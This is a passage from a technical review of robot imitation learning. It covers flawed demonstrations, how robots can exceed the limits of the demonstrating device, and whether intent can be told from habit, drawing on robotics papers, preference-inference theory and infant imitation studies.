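Errors of the same kind in the training data reduced success less. The team added fixed offsets to the joint readings in demonstrations of a test tube task. In this task, one arm hands the tube to the other, which puts it in a rack. With 100 correct demonstrations, the policy succeeded at the precise stage in 63.3% of 30 trials. With 25 correct demonstrations and 75 with offsets, it succeeded in 66.7%. When all 100 had offsets, success fell to 26.7%. When the offsets averaged to zero across the dataset, success was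 20%, since no individual recording was correct.

The team's explanation is that contradictory readings lead a policy to depend more on its cameras. A policy trained only on consistent readings lacks this protection, which may be why a wrong zero point on the working robot was so damaging. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the success rates of 63.3% and 66.7% are indistinguishable, but the drop to 26.7% is too large to be chance.

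### Letting operators call on the robot's own abilities

A robot does not have to share all the limits of the device used to control it. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) list movements that are easy for a robot but hard to demonstrate, such as keeping an exact orientation while moving, returning to exactly the same viewpoint, or turning a wrist through several full revolutions. They programmed these as routines that the operator starts by voice, menu or button. The recording stores each button press as an extra action, so the policy also learns to start the routines.

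To test this without a biased operator, the researchers took existing human demonstrations of robomimic's Square task and inserted a move to a fixed viewpoint above the peg. Trained on these modified demonstrations, a policy using only the wrist camera succeeded in 53.1% of 1,500 simulated runs, compared with 37.2% when trained on the originals. It still started the move before it was holding the nut in 163 runs and chose the wrong one of three viewpoints in 219.

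On a real robot, a policy that could start an unscrewing routine opened a container in 14 of 21 attempts. A policy trained to reproduce the same motion step by step succeeded in only 8, because the robot lifted the cap too early. A cap that has turned once looks the same as a closed one. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of the difference. The approach also works only for limits that someone has noticed and written a routine for.

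### Finding a shorter path than the demonstrator's

In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) let the robot find better movements by practice. They assume that the demonstrator knows the task and does as well as the device allows. With a joystick that controls one axis at a time, the demonstrator moves the gripper across, then forward, then down, although the robot could move diagonally. Behaviour cloning would reproduce this indirect path. Their method ignores the demonstrated actions and learns from the order of the states in the demonstration.

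A network f learns how close each state is to the goal. For step t of a demonstration with T steps, its target is

f(s_t) = δ^(T − t)

where δ is a number slightly below 1. If δ is 0.95, the goal has a value of 1, a state 8 steps before it has 0.66, and a state 20 steps before it has 0.36. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. Its reward for moving from one state to the next is

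reward = f(next state) − f(current state)

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the value at the end minus the value at the start, whatever the route. But reinforcement learning gives less weight to rewards that come later, so a shorter route is worth more.

An earlier method with the same reward trained f towards zero on everything the robot did by itself, to avoid crediting it for meaningless states. But this meant that leaving the staircase for a shortcut counted as a loss of progress, so the robot learned to stay on the demonstrated path.

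Li, Jain and colleagues first work out which new states f can judge reliably. They run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its output varies. If the output varies less than it does for the most uncertain demonstrated state, they treat the new state as reliable. When the robot travels from one reliable state to another, the states in between receive values that rise smoothly:

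f = δ^ρ

Here ρ is the number of steps to the goal, and it changes evenly between its values at the two reliable states. Suppose the robot leaves the staircase 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it four steps later, at a point 8 steps from the goal. The three states between get 17, 14 and 11 for ρ, so f rises from 0.36 through 0.42, 0.49 and 0.57 to 0.66. The robot now earns a reward at every step of the shortcut. Stretches that don't connect two reliable states keep a target of zero. Early in training, most of the interpolated values are also set to zero at random, until the network is more dependable.

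In a simple grid world, the demonstrations followed the top row and then the right-hand column, but the robot could also move diagonally. Only the new method found the diagonal path. In a simulated maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration. The new method always reached the goal and took 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the earlier method. Behaviour cloning reached the goal 12% of the time.

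The researchers also used a joystick that controlled one axis at a time to record demonstrations of a picking task, then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. The cloned policy took 100 seconds, while the new one took 12 (11 according to the abstract of the 2026 conference version).

So a robot can overcome the limits of the device used to demonstrate a task, but it needs somewhere safe to practise and a task with a recognisable end state. Wiping a table until it looks clean would be harder to score. The method also discards the person's route whether or not there was a reason for it, so a detour that kept a knife away from a bystander gets no more reward than one that the joystick forced.

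### Demonstrations without a robot

People can also demonstrate with their own hands, on video or while holding a gripper, which avoids the awkward control device. However, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImMimic* that operators practise with a teleoperation system until their movements suit the robot, a useful correction that is missing when someone is filmed doing a task. The path of the hand then transfers fairly well, but speed, reach and finger placement often do not.

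Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, measured the trouble with speed and reach. They gave 15 people a hand-held gripper and scored how well a robot could follow each movement. One model, trained on the robot's own motion, estimates the command that would take the gripper from one recorded pose to the next. A second model predicts where the robot would actually end up. For each of the three position coordinates and three angles,

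score = exp(−|predicted − demonstrated| / σ)

and the overall score is the average of the six. If σ is 1 cm, a gap of 2 mm scores 0.82 and a gap of 1 cm scores 0.37. Because both models learned from movements inside a set workspace, a low score can also mean that a movement is merely unfamiliar to them.

Without feedback, people often left the robot's workspace while carrying a peg past an obstacle, and they traced circles faster than the robot arm could move. The researchers then gave them feedback through vibration in the handle, a coloured display after each attempt, or both. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded.

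| Feedback to the demonstrator | Inserting the peg | Tracing circles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Display | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Practice doesn't easily explain why the display helped more with a task about position and the vibration more with a task about speed, though each group had only five people. Vibration alone also made the peg movements more varied, which probably explains why the policies trained on them did worse even though the robot could follow the movements more easily.

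Takahashi and colleagues also left low-scoring stretches out of the training data. With only the first half of the demonstrations from people who received both kinds of feedback, this raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circle task. With all the demonstrations, leaving them out made almost no difference, presumably because people had learned by the later demonstrations to move in ways the robot could follow.

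Liu and colleagues studied differences in the hand. They filmed 100 human demonstrations of each task, estimated the hand's pose in every frame and converted it to joint angles for two grippers and two robot hands. They also recorded five teleoperated demonstrations with each device. The action distance measures how far the converted human movements were from the teleoperated ones. It combines position and orientation and excludes differences in timing. The other columns give successes in ten attempts, first with the five robot demonstrations alone and then with the human videos added by their method.

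| Device on the arm | Action distance | Picking and placing | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin Ray gripper, two fingers | 0.065 | 10, then 10 | 6, then 7 |
| Robotiq gripper, two fingers | 0.066 | 4, then 10 | 0, then 4 |
| Ability hand, five fingers | 0.075 | 8, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
| Allegro hand, four fingers | 0.078 | 0, then 10 | 10, then 10 |

The more human-looking hands were further from human movement than the grippers. Liu and colleagues suggest that a hand's mounting and the arm it is attached to matter as much as its fingers. They also conclude that policies gain more from human video when the distance from human movement is small, but their results support this only loosely, since the Allegro hand had the largest distance and gained the most in picking and placing.

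One method pairs each moment of a human video with a similar moment in a robot demonstration and trains on blends of the two, gradually increasing the robot's share. Pairing moments by the path of the hand worked better than pairing them by appearance. When a Robotiq gripper had to flip a bagel with a spatula, it succeeded in all ten attempts with pairing by hand path, in five with pairing by appearance, and in eight when the videos were simply added to the training data.

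Some grips did not transfer at all. The Ability hand failed every hammering attempt because its short thumb let the index finger knock the hammer out of line. The Allegro hand was too large to hold the spatula firmly and flipped the bagel in at most two attempts out of ten. Operators who steered these two hands themselves succeeded in at most 30% of their attempts to record the hammering task, so better conversion of human movement would probably not have been enough.

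## Whether purpose can be told from habit by watching

A detour forced by a joystick may have the same shape as one taken to keep a knife away from a bystander. To remove the first and keep the second, a robot needs to know the person's intent, but a demonstration records only the person's movements.

### What the person would keep

When circumstances change, people work to preserve an intended feature of a movement, or would at least endorse it, but they drop a habit without losing anything they care about. Someone who passes a post on the left as a strategy would go right if the left were blocked, and would consider the task equally well done. A preference is a feature that a person would go to some trouble to keep, such as carrying soup the long way round to avoid a child's chair, but would give up if it became too much trouble.

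An obvious test is to make a feature costly and see whether the person keeps it. Some cases show that the test needs care.

Suppose a cook taps the pan twice before serving an omelette and says it is just a habit. When the cook stops tapping for a week, more omelettes tear. The taps may have loosened the egg, or the cook may have been listening for the sound of a set underside. Either way, the taps had a purpose that the cook couldn't state. "Without loss" therefore has to refer to results the person cares about, whatever they say about the movement.

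Suppose a left-handed surgeon always approaches an incision from the same angle, and asks a nurse who is in the way to move. The angle looks intentional. But if the surgeon could work equally well with the right hand, the angle might not matter to them. They would still want a clear view and a safe distance from the artery. Whether a feature counts as intended depends on which circumstances change, and in robot learning the body usually changes, from the human's to the robot's.

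In the last case, an operator steers a robot arm around a cable that crosses the table. Someone removes the cable, and the operator keeps steering around where it used to be. The movement is the same, but a detour that was intended has become a habit. A careless test would classify it as intent because it survived a change in circumstances. The operator's behaviour after the change is evidence of what they want only if they have noticed the change. Even infants seem to find such needless detours odd. Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, describe experiments in which infants looked longer, a usual sign of surprise, when an agent kept making a detour after its obstacle had gone.

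### A wall on the right

Imagine an operator who carries a cup past a post and nearly always passes it on the right. Perhaps they want to avoid the left side, where a laptop stands, and would accept up to 50 cm of extra travel to do so. Or perhaps they don't care about the side and swing right by habit. Let both explanations predict a pass on the right 95% of the time. If 95 of 100 demonstrations go right, the odds between the explanations change by a factor of

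(0.95 / 0.95)⁹⁵ × (0.05 / 0.05)⁵ = 1

The demonstrations leave the odds exactly where they were, and a million more would do the same.

Now a wall appears on the right and makes that route 30 cm longer. An operator who wants to avoid the left would still go right, say, 90% of the time, while an operator with a loose habit would go right only 20% of the time. Each pass on the right multiplies the odds in favour of avoidance by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so three passes multiply them by about 91. This works only if the wall leaves the right-hand route open, because if the route were closed, the operator would have to go left under either explanation.

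A third possibility is that the operator's habit is so firm that they follow the wall round without considering the left, which also predicts a pass on the right 90% of the time. The three passes don't distinguish a firm habit from avoidance. A longer wall might, but an even firmer habit or a stronger dislike of the left could also explain that result. Each new situation rules out some combinations of goal and decision rule but not others.

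### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour ends this regress. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives a value to every action in every situation, so it represents what the person wants. The planner p turns R into behaviour, and contains all the person's skills, biases and habits. If π now stands for the person's own behaviour, an explanation fits when

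p(R) = π

Even if an observer knows a person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, any reward function R still fits. This is because the planner p could ignore R and always produce π.

Such a planner looks contrived, and scientists normally deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both p and R. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

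- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces π.
- The person wants to make exactly the movements they make. R is 1 for the action in π and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates exactly the movements they make, and the planner always picks the worst action.

Anyone who has a fitting pair can reconstruct π by applying p to R, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair consists of π plus a few lines of code, so a sensible explanation can be little simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex, because it also has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's preferences would have to include by how much. They offer this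 last step as a conjecture, but even if the explanations are equally simple, simplicity can't be used to select the sensible one. Reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so a person who skilfully cleans a table is about as simple to describe as one who wants it dirty and chooses the worst actions for that goal.

Behaviour cloning amounts to the second absurd explanation, since its loss favours only the operator's exact action. This is harmless as long as the robot's situation matches the operator's.

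People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, and the proof doesn't show that those goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption is that an operator doesn't want to spill the cup. That assumption doesn't help with the post, where a reasonable person could be avoiding the laptop or following a habit. Complete knowledge of π would show what the operator would do in front of every possible wall, but whether giving up the right-hand route would be a loss to them depends on R.

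### More situations and more people

Earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite shows that if a person always chose perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would reveal their goal, apart from harmless changes of scale. This guarantee does not hold when we don't know how rational the person is.

In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The same call is therefore consistent with opposite goals. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would show which goal she has, provided she acts sensibly on what she knows.

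That is usually safe to assume at a table with a cup and a post. Varied situations are therefore very useful to a robot team in practice, but they work only with an assumption about the operator. The assumption is safer when the change is obvious and the operator has time to adapt to it, which was not the case for the operator who never noticed that the cable had gone.

Recording several people helps in a different way. If ten operators each picked a side by independent habit, with even chances, all ten would pass on the right only once in 1,024 times, so their agreement would suggest a reason in the task. But if being right-handed gives each of them a 0.9 probability of going right, all ten will do so 35% of the time. Operators who learned from the same supervisor, or who struggle with the same joint limit, will agree even more often. Low variance is a weak sign of importance for the same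 reason. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If some operators pass on each side and all of them succeed, the task requires neither side, though the side may still matter to the person who will live with the robot.

### Learning the biases along with the goal

If nobody knows how people turn goals into actions, a computer might learn that from data too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Each moved around random 14 × 14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, or misjudged the risk of slipping into a penalty. Half of the 12 also made random errors.

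A neural network served as the planner, and training adjusted both the network and the guessed goals to match the demonstrators' behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this could work only with extra assumptions. Every version assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. One version also received the true goals for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Another started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, and so assumed that people are nearly competent. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum.

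| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans perfectly, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Unknown biases, true goals known for most examples | 89.5% |
| Unknown biases, nearly competent | 86.4% |
| Unknown biases, no assumption of competence | 2.6% |

The version in the last row learned almost useless goals, yet it predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from competence. The pattern was the same with biased demonstrators. Presumably the network stored the behaviour in the planner and left the goal nearly empty. A team choosing the model that best predicted its operators' actions would have chosen this one.

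Learning the biases also has a drawback, because the network plans less accurately than an exact program. On the perfect demonstrator, an exact program scored 98.1%, while the two successful learned versions scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning, but their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact program scored at least 87.5% on every demonstrator without random errors, but only 8.7% on one that planned perfectly and sometimes made random errors, as real operators certainly do. Its average across all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, well below both learned versions.

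This took thousands of examples from simulated demonstrators in a very simple world. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may also fail for robot operators, since a person's style in one arm task predicts little about their style in another.

Biases can even help an observer who knows about them infer what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can try for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't infer the preference from their path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

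### Showing a task and doing it

So far the operator might as well be unaware of the robot. People who know that someone is learning from them move differently, and the difference carries information about purpose. In Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, the model of a teacher begins with an observer who sees a path j and works out how likely each goal R is, taking all goals as equally likely beforehand:

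belief(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′)

The sum covers all the possible goals R′. The teacher then favours paths that lead the observer to the right goal:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ belief(R | j)^α

A larger α means a more deliberate teacher. Suppose the goal is in the upper right corner of a grid, and the only alternative is in the lower right. Someone who is just doing the task goes up first half the time and right first half the time. Someone heading for the lower corner goes up first only 10% of the time. After a first move up, the observer therefore puts the probability that the goal is the upper corner at 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. After a first move right, the observer puts it at 0.5 / 1.4, or 36%. A teacher goes up first 70% of the time when α is 1 and 84% of the time when α is 2.

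People behaved roughly this way in two experiments. In the first, run online with 59 participants, some earned money for reaching the goal (doing) and others for how well a partner did after watching them (showing). On trials where the path could make the goal clearer, people who were showing chose the clearer path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were doing. In the second experiment, with 58 people, coloured tiles were either safe or cost points. People who were showing wandered across several safe colours and looped back and forth over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were doing. A standard program for inferring rewards learned the true values of the tiles better from the showing paths, although it is built on the assumption that people are simply doing the task.

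A program that infers goals uses a loop over the blue tiles as evidence that blue is safe, but behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the loop. Policies trained on demonstrations with added detours have kept most of the extra distance, so telling operators to "show the robot clearly" could make a cloned policy worse. None of these participants was teaching a robot, so how much operators exaggerate for a machine is unknown.

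In a separate paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that demonstration works as communication because both sides understand that the actor means to convey something. A pause, a repetition or an exaggerated movement can then mark a step as essential. In a robot dataset, the same pause looks like hesitation. The operator could instead explain the step in words. In a teaching game described in *Show or Tell?* (2020), demonstration was less likely than language to convey nuance, but language suffered more when teacher and learner perceived different things, and robot operators often see things that the robot doesn't.

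### What infants make of an odd movement

Humans face the same problem from about the first year of life, and one famous experiment seemed to show that they solve it. Gergely and colleagues had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. The researchers' interpretation matches the counterfactual test for intent. When the adult's hands were free, she must have had a reason to use her head, because she could have used her hands instead, but when she was holding the blanket, she used her head only because her hands were occupied.

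The result has held up in similar conditions, but other researchers have offered simpler explanations. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. They first repeated the original finding: 10 of 14 infants copied the free-handed adult and 4 of 14 copied the wrapped one. Then they had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that infants could get used to it. This time 11 of 15 copied the head touch, even though the adult couldn't use her hands. If infants were reasoning about her constraints, copying should have stayed at least as rare as before, because they had seen for longer that her hands were occupied. In the reverse test, the researchers placed bright smiley faces next to a free-handed adult, and 8 of 15 copied her, too few infants to show a difference.

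Another account, reviewed in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017), starts from posture. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, so they may find a head touch easier to copy from an adult who does the same. In support of this, infants often copied an adult whose hands rested on two balls on the table, and seldom copied one who held her hands in the air. But this account can't explain why infants who had got used to the blanket copied an adult wrapped in it. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) also argues that the posture results have other explanations.

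Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. But the adult in these studies didn't pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed the blanket. Age could also matter, because Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, found that selective copying fades during that year. The children in Heimann's first study averaged 16.6 months old, but those in the second averaged only 13.3, so age is unlikely to explain both results.

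It is therefore uncertain whether infants of this age work out why an adult acted as she did. The psychologists face a problem similar to the robot's when they try to explain why infants copy, because several explanations fit what they observe. They make progress by changing the experiment, as with the early blanket, so that the explanations lead to different predictions.

### Useless steps in a clear box

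Older children sometimes copy far more than they need to. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, where the reward was. Each participant tried both an opaque box and a clear one, in which anyone could see that the first step did nothing. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

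| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did, and mostly skipped it when they could. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the step with the opaque one. The children copied it with both boxes. They were alone in the room and had been told they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker.

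The children are unlikely to have copied the irrelevant step for lack of understanding, since other studies show that children of this age can pick out irrelevant actions. Horner and Whiten suggest that children pay more attention to actions than to results, and that they may have thought the step was intentional. The demonstrator had performed it three times before their first attempt, without any sign that it was a mistake. In another study that Horner and Whiten discuss, three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action after a single demonstration in which the adult said "oops" after performing it.

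Behaviour cloning can copy a visibly useless step, as the children did with the clear box. The policy learns the step if the operator performs it regularly, even if the camera records the stick hitting a barrier in every demonstration.

In other respects, children imitate differently from cloned policies. Children copied whole steps after a handful of demonstrations, whereas a cloned policy fits joint positions and picks up the operator's speed and angle of approach along with the step. Children also know the step's purpose and other ways to achieve it. Every infant who watched the head touch also pressed the lamp by hand, but a policy trained only on head touches has no second method. A child who knows that adults usually have reasons can reasonably copy a stranger's deliberate action, and can decide not to copy it on hearing "oops". A cloned policy keeps the mistaken step unless someone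 removes it from the data or designs the training to use the remark.

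## Methods for keeping the purpose and dropping the habit

A child who hears "oops" learns something about the purpose of a movement that the movement doesn't show. Robot engineers have looked for similar information in who recorded a demonstration, how well the trained robot performs, and when people step in to correct it. Most of this information concerns success, so it helps to remove poor performance, but habits are harder to remove. An operator who passes a post at 10 cm when 6 cm would be enough still delivers the cup, so information about success alone gives no basis for changing the distance.

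### Estimating who is skilled

When a dataset lists who made each demonstration, training can give more weight to skilled people without anyone having to grade them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone aims for the same ideal action but that less expert people scatter more widely around it. Each person has an expertise ρ between 0 and 1. If the policy's probabilities form a single bell curve with variance σ², the loss for one recorded action is, apart from a constant,

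loss = ρ × (π(o) − a)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(σ² / ρ)

The first term gives less weight to errors in predicting the actions of people with low expertise values. The second stops the program from lowering everyone's expertise value to zero. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise values together, so a person's value falls if their actions are often far from what the policy predicts.

By this measure, a steady habit looks like skill. Suppose one operator passes the post at 10 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and another passes it at 8 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If both give the same number of demonstrations, ordinary squared error would make the policy pass at 9 cm. Expertise weighting counts the second operator's actions only about 6% as much as the first's, so the policy passes at 9.9 cm. The weighting favors the first operator for being more consistent, even though the second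 was closer to the 6 cm that the task needs.

On robomimic's Square task, the method outperformed an ordinary policy with memory, raising success from 66.0% to 72.7% for the better pair of operators and from 39.3% to 46.7% for the worse pair. But when Beliaev and colleagues pooled data from all six operators, where the method should have helped most, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

A more recent method gets at skill by guessing who did what. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, treat each person's data as a mixture in which a share α of the actions comes from a good policy and the rest from a poor one. Both policies are the same for everyone, and only α differs. A classifier learns to guess which person produced each action. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. An action from the good policy then came from the first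 person with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

and an action from the poor policy came from that person with probability 10%. The guess about the person therefore indicates how good the action is.

The program doesn't know the shares, so it starts from random values, scores every action, recalculates each person's share as the fraction of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats. This separates two kinds of action but can't determine which kind is good. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour fits a goal and its opposite equally well. An expert therefore has to check a few actions. The researchers used five checked actions, though one worked about as well. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, earning more reward for actions with higher scores, while the program keeps updating the scores.

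In the tests, four simulated bodies had to learn to move. With six demonstrators whose shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the program estimated the shares almost perfectly. A four-legged body earned an average reward of 6,085, compared with 1,428 for the 2022 method and 5,660 for a method that received only the good actions. The 2022 method was at a disadvantage because it learned only from the recordings and couldn't practise.

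The estimates were worse when all the demonstrators were poor. Six demonstrators of a two-legged walker had true shares of good actions between 0.05 and 0.15, but the program estimated 0.18 to 0.29, and 57% of the actions it labelled good were poor. Practice reduced that figure to 8%. But Pan and colleagues had also set how much of the data to treat as good during practice, using the true average, which a team with real operators wouldn't know. When they doubled this setting from 10% to 20% for the four-legged body, its reward fell from 5,932 to 1,756.

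The "demonstrators" were also mixtures of an early and a late version of one simulated policy, so they lacked the personal styles by which a classifier could recognise real people. If a skilled operator always tilts the wrist, the classifier may learn to identify that person by the tilt, and the program may then reward the robot for tilting too.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Teams can also delete doubtful demonstrations before training. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* looked for signs of quality in the motion itself. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

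I = H(a) − H(a | o)

H(a) is how unpredictable the actions are overall, and H(a | o) is how unpredictable they remain once the observation is known. A demonstration scores well if it contributes actions that are varied but follow from the situation. A random twitch lowers the score, but a detour that the operator always makes at the same place does not, because it is perfectly predictable. The method also has trouble with several tasks at once, because it could keep only the easiest ones.

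Other methods measure a demonstration's effect on the trained policy. *CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how the policy would change if one demonstration counted for slightly more or less, without retraining it. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, describe it as ranking demonstrations by their causal effect on the robot's performance. They also describe DataMIL, which estimates influence to find the data that most improves learning of a task, and SCIZOR, which removes individual steps that are redundant or of little value for progress. In simplified form, the quantity that an influence method estimates is

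influence of demonstration i = success of the policy trained with i − success of the policy trained without i

A harmless habit leaves both success rates the same, so it adds nothing to the influence. If every operator has the habit, selecting demonstrations can't remove it. Measuring progress seems more promising for habits that waste time, such as circling an object before grasping it. But an operator who waits for someone to point makes no visible progress either.

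Even obvious failures can be hard to filter out. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) used three simulated pick-and-place tasks with 80 demonstrations each. In 64 of them, the gripper opened partway through the lift and dropped the object. Because this fault affects only one phase of the movement, Bedi divided each demonstration into four phases, found the best quality measure for each phase, and averaged the resulting rankings. Bedi then compared this method with two simpler ones. Each method kept the 60 highest-ranked demonstrations, and for each result Bedi averaged the success of five trained policies.

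| How the demonstrations were selected | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| One measure for the whole movement | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| One measure applied within every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different measure for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| Only clean demonstrations | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |

Choosing a separate measure for each phase was never the best method and was the worst of the three on two tasks. Bedi attributes this to dilution, in which the scores from phases without a fault mask the low score from the phase with one. Suppose a faulty demonstration ranks at 0.1 in the lift, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.7 in each of the other three phases. Its average is (0.1 + 3 × 0.7) / 4 = 0.55. A clean demonstration that ranks at 0.9 in the lift but 0.4 in each of the other phases averages 0.525, so the faulty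 one scores higher.

The test is harsh because only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 faulty ones among the 60 kept. The results are also noisy. On Task 2, the five policies trained after phase-by-phase selection had success rates of 90%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%. The exact order of the methods is therefore uncertain, but the extra work of choosing four measures brought no visible benefit. Bedi also concludes that the best measures don't carry over between tasks, although the same measure was best on Tasks 1 and 2 in three of the four phases.

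A program can try to repair faulty data instead of deleting it. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) sort the recorded states and actions by how unusual they are compared with similar ones, then label the more typical half clean and the other half noisy. Diffusion models trained on the clean half then replace each noisy action with one that fits its state, and each noisy state with one that fits its action.

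This makes sense for the errors the researchers had in mind, such as random sensor glitches. They also compare each sample only with its neighbours, so that rare but essential moments, such as closing the gripper, don't count as errors merely because they are rare. But if most operators habitually swing wide around the post, the wide swing is typical, and the program might "repair" the demonstration of the one operator who takes the direct route.

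### Assuming that people meant something simpler

People learning to steer a robot arm in air hockey sometimes miss the puck, but they presumably mean to hit it every time. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) turn this idea into a training objective. They assume that people have a simple policy in mind and that their mistakes make it look more complicated than it is.

The method first surrounds each recorded action a with a set C of actions the person might have meant, namely all those within a distance Δ of a. The loss for that observation and action becomes

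loss = − Σ R(a′) × log π(a′ | o)

where the sum runs over the actions a′ in C, and R(a′) is the probability that the person meant a′. If Δ is zero, C contains only the recorded action, R is 1, and this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

Nobody knows what the person meant, so the method takes R from the policy it is training:

R(a′) = π(a′ | o) / P

P is the total probability that the policy gives to actions in C. Substituting this into the loss and rearranging splits it into two parts:

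loss = H(R) − log P

H(R), the entropy of R, is high when the policy spreads its probability over several actions in the set and zero when only one of them has any probability. The second part is high when the policy puts most of its probability on actions outside the set. Suppose C contains three actions, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 outside C. Then P is 0.8, and R is 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.90 and the second part is 0.22, for a loss of 1.12. Moving all the probability to any one of the three actions would reduce the loss to zero.

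The recorded action is therefore treated like any other action in its set. The other demonstrations determine which action the policy outputs, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations. The network learns actions that fit many neighbouring sets at once, and these vary more smoothly than the recorded actions.

In the user study, 20 people practised with a joystick for two to five minutes and then played air hockey through the robot for two minutes each. Sagheb and Losey trained robots on samples of between 10 and 160 seconds of this pooled play, with 50 rounds of training and testing per method. Robots trained with the new loss hit the puck more often than robots trained by ordinary cloning, by a simplified form of expertise weighting, or by a method that favours the most common actions (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They took less time per hit. They travelled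 no less distance per hit than the robots trained with expertise weighting, but those robots mostly stayed near their starting position and often missed.

All 50 rounds drew on the same 20 people, so the p-values don't account for how much results might differ with another group. The method also did better on robomimic's Can task, where its relative gain in success rate was 21% over ordinary cloning and 15% over a policy with memory.

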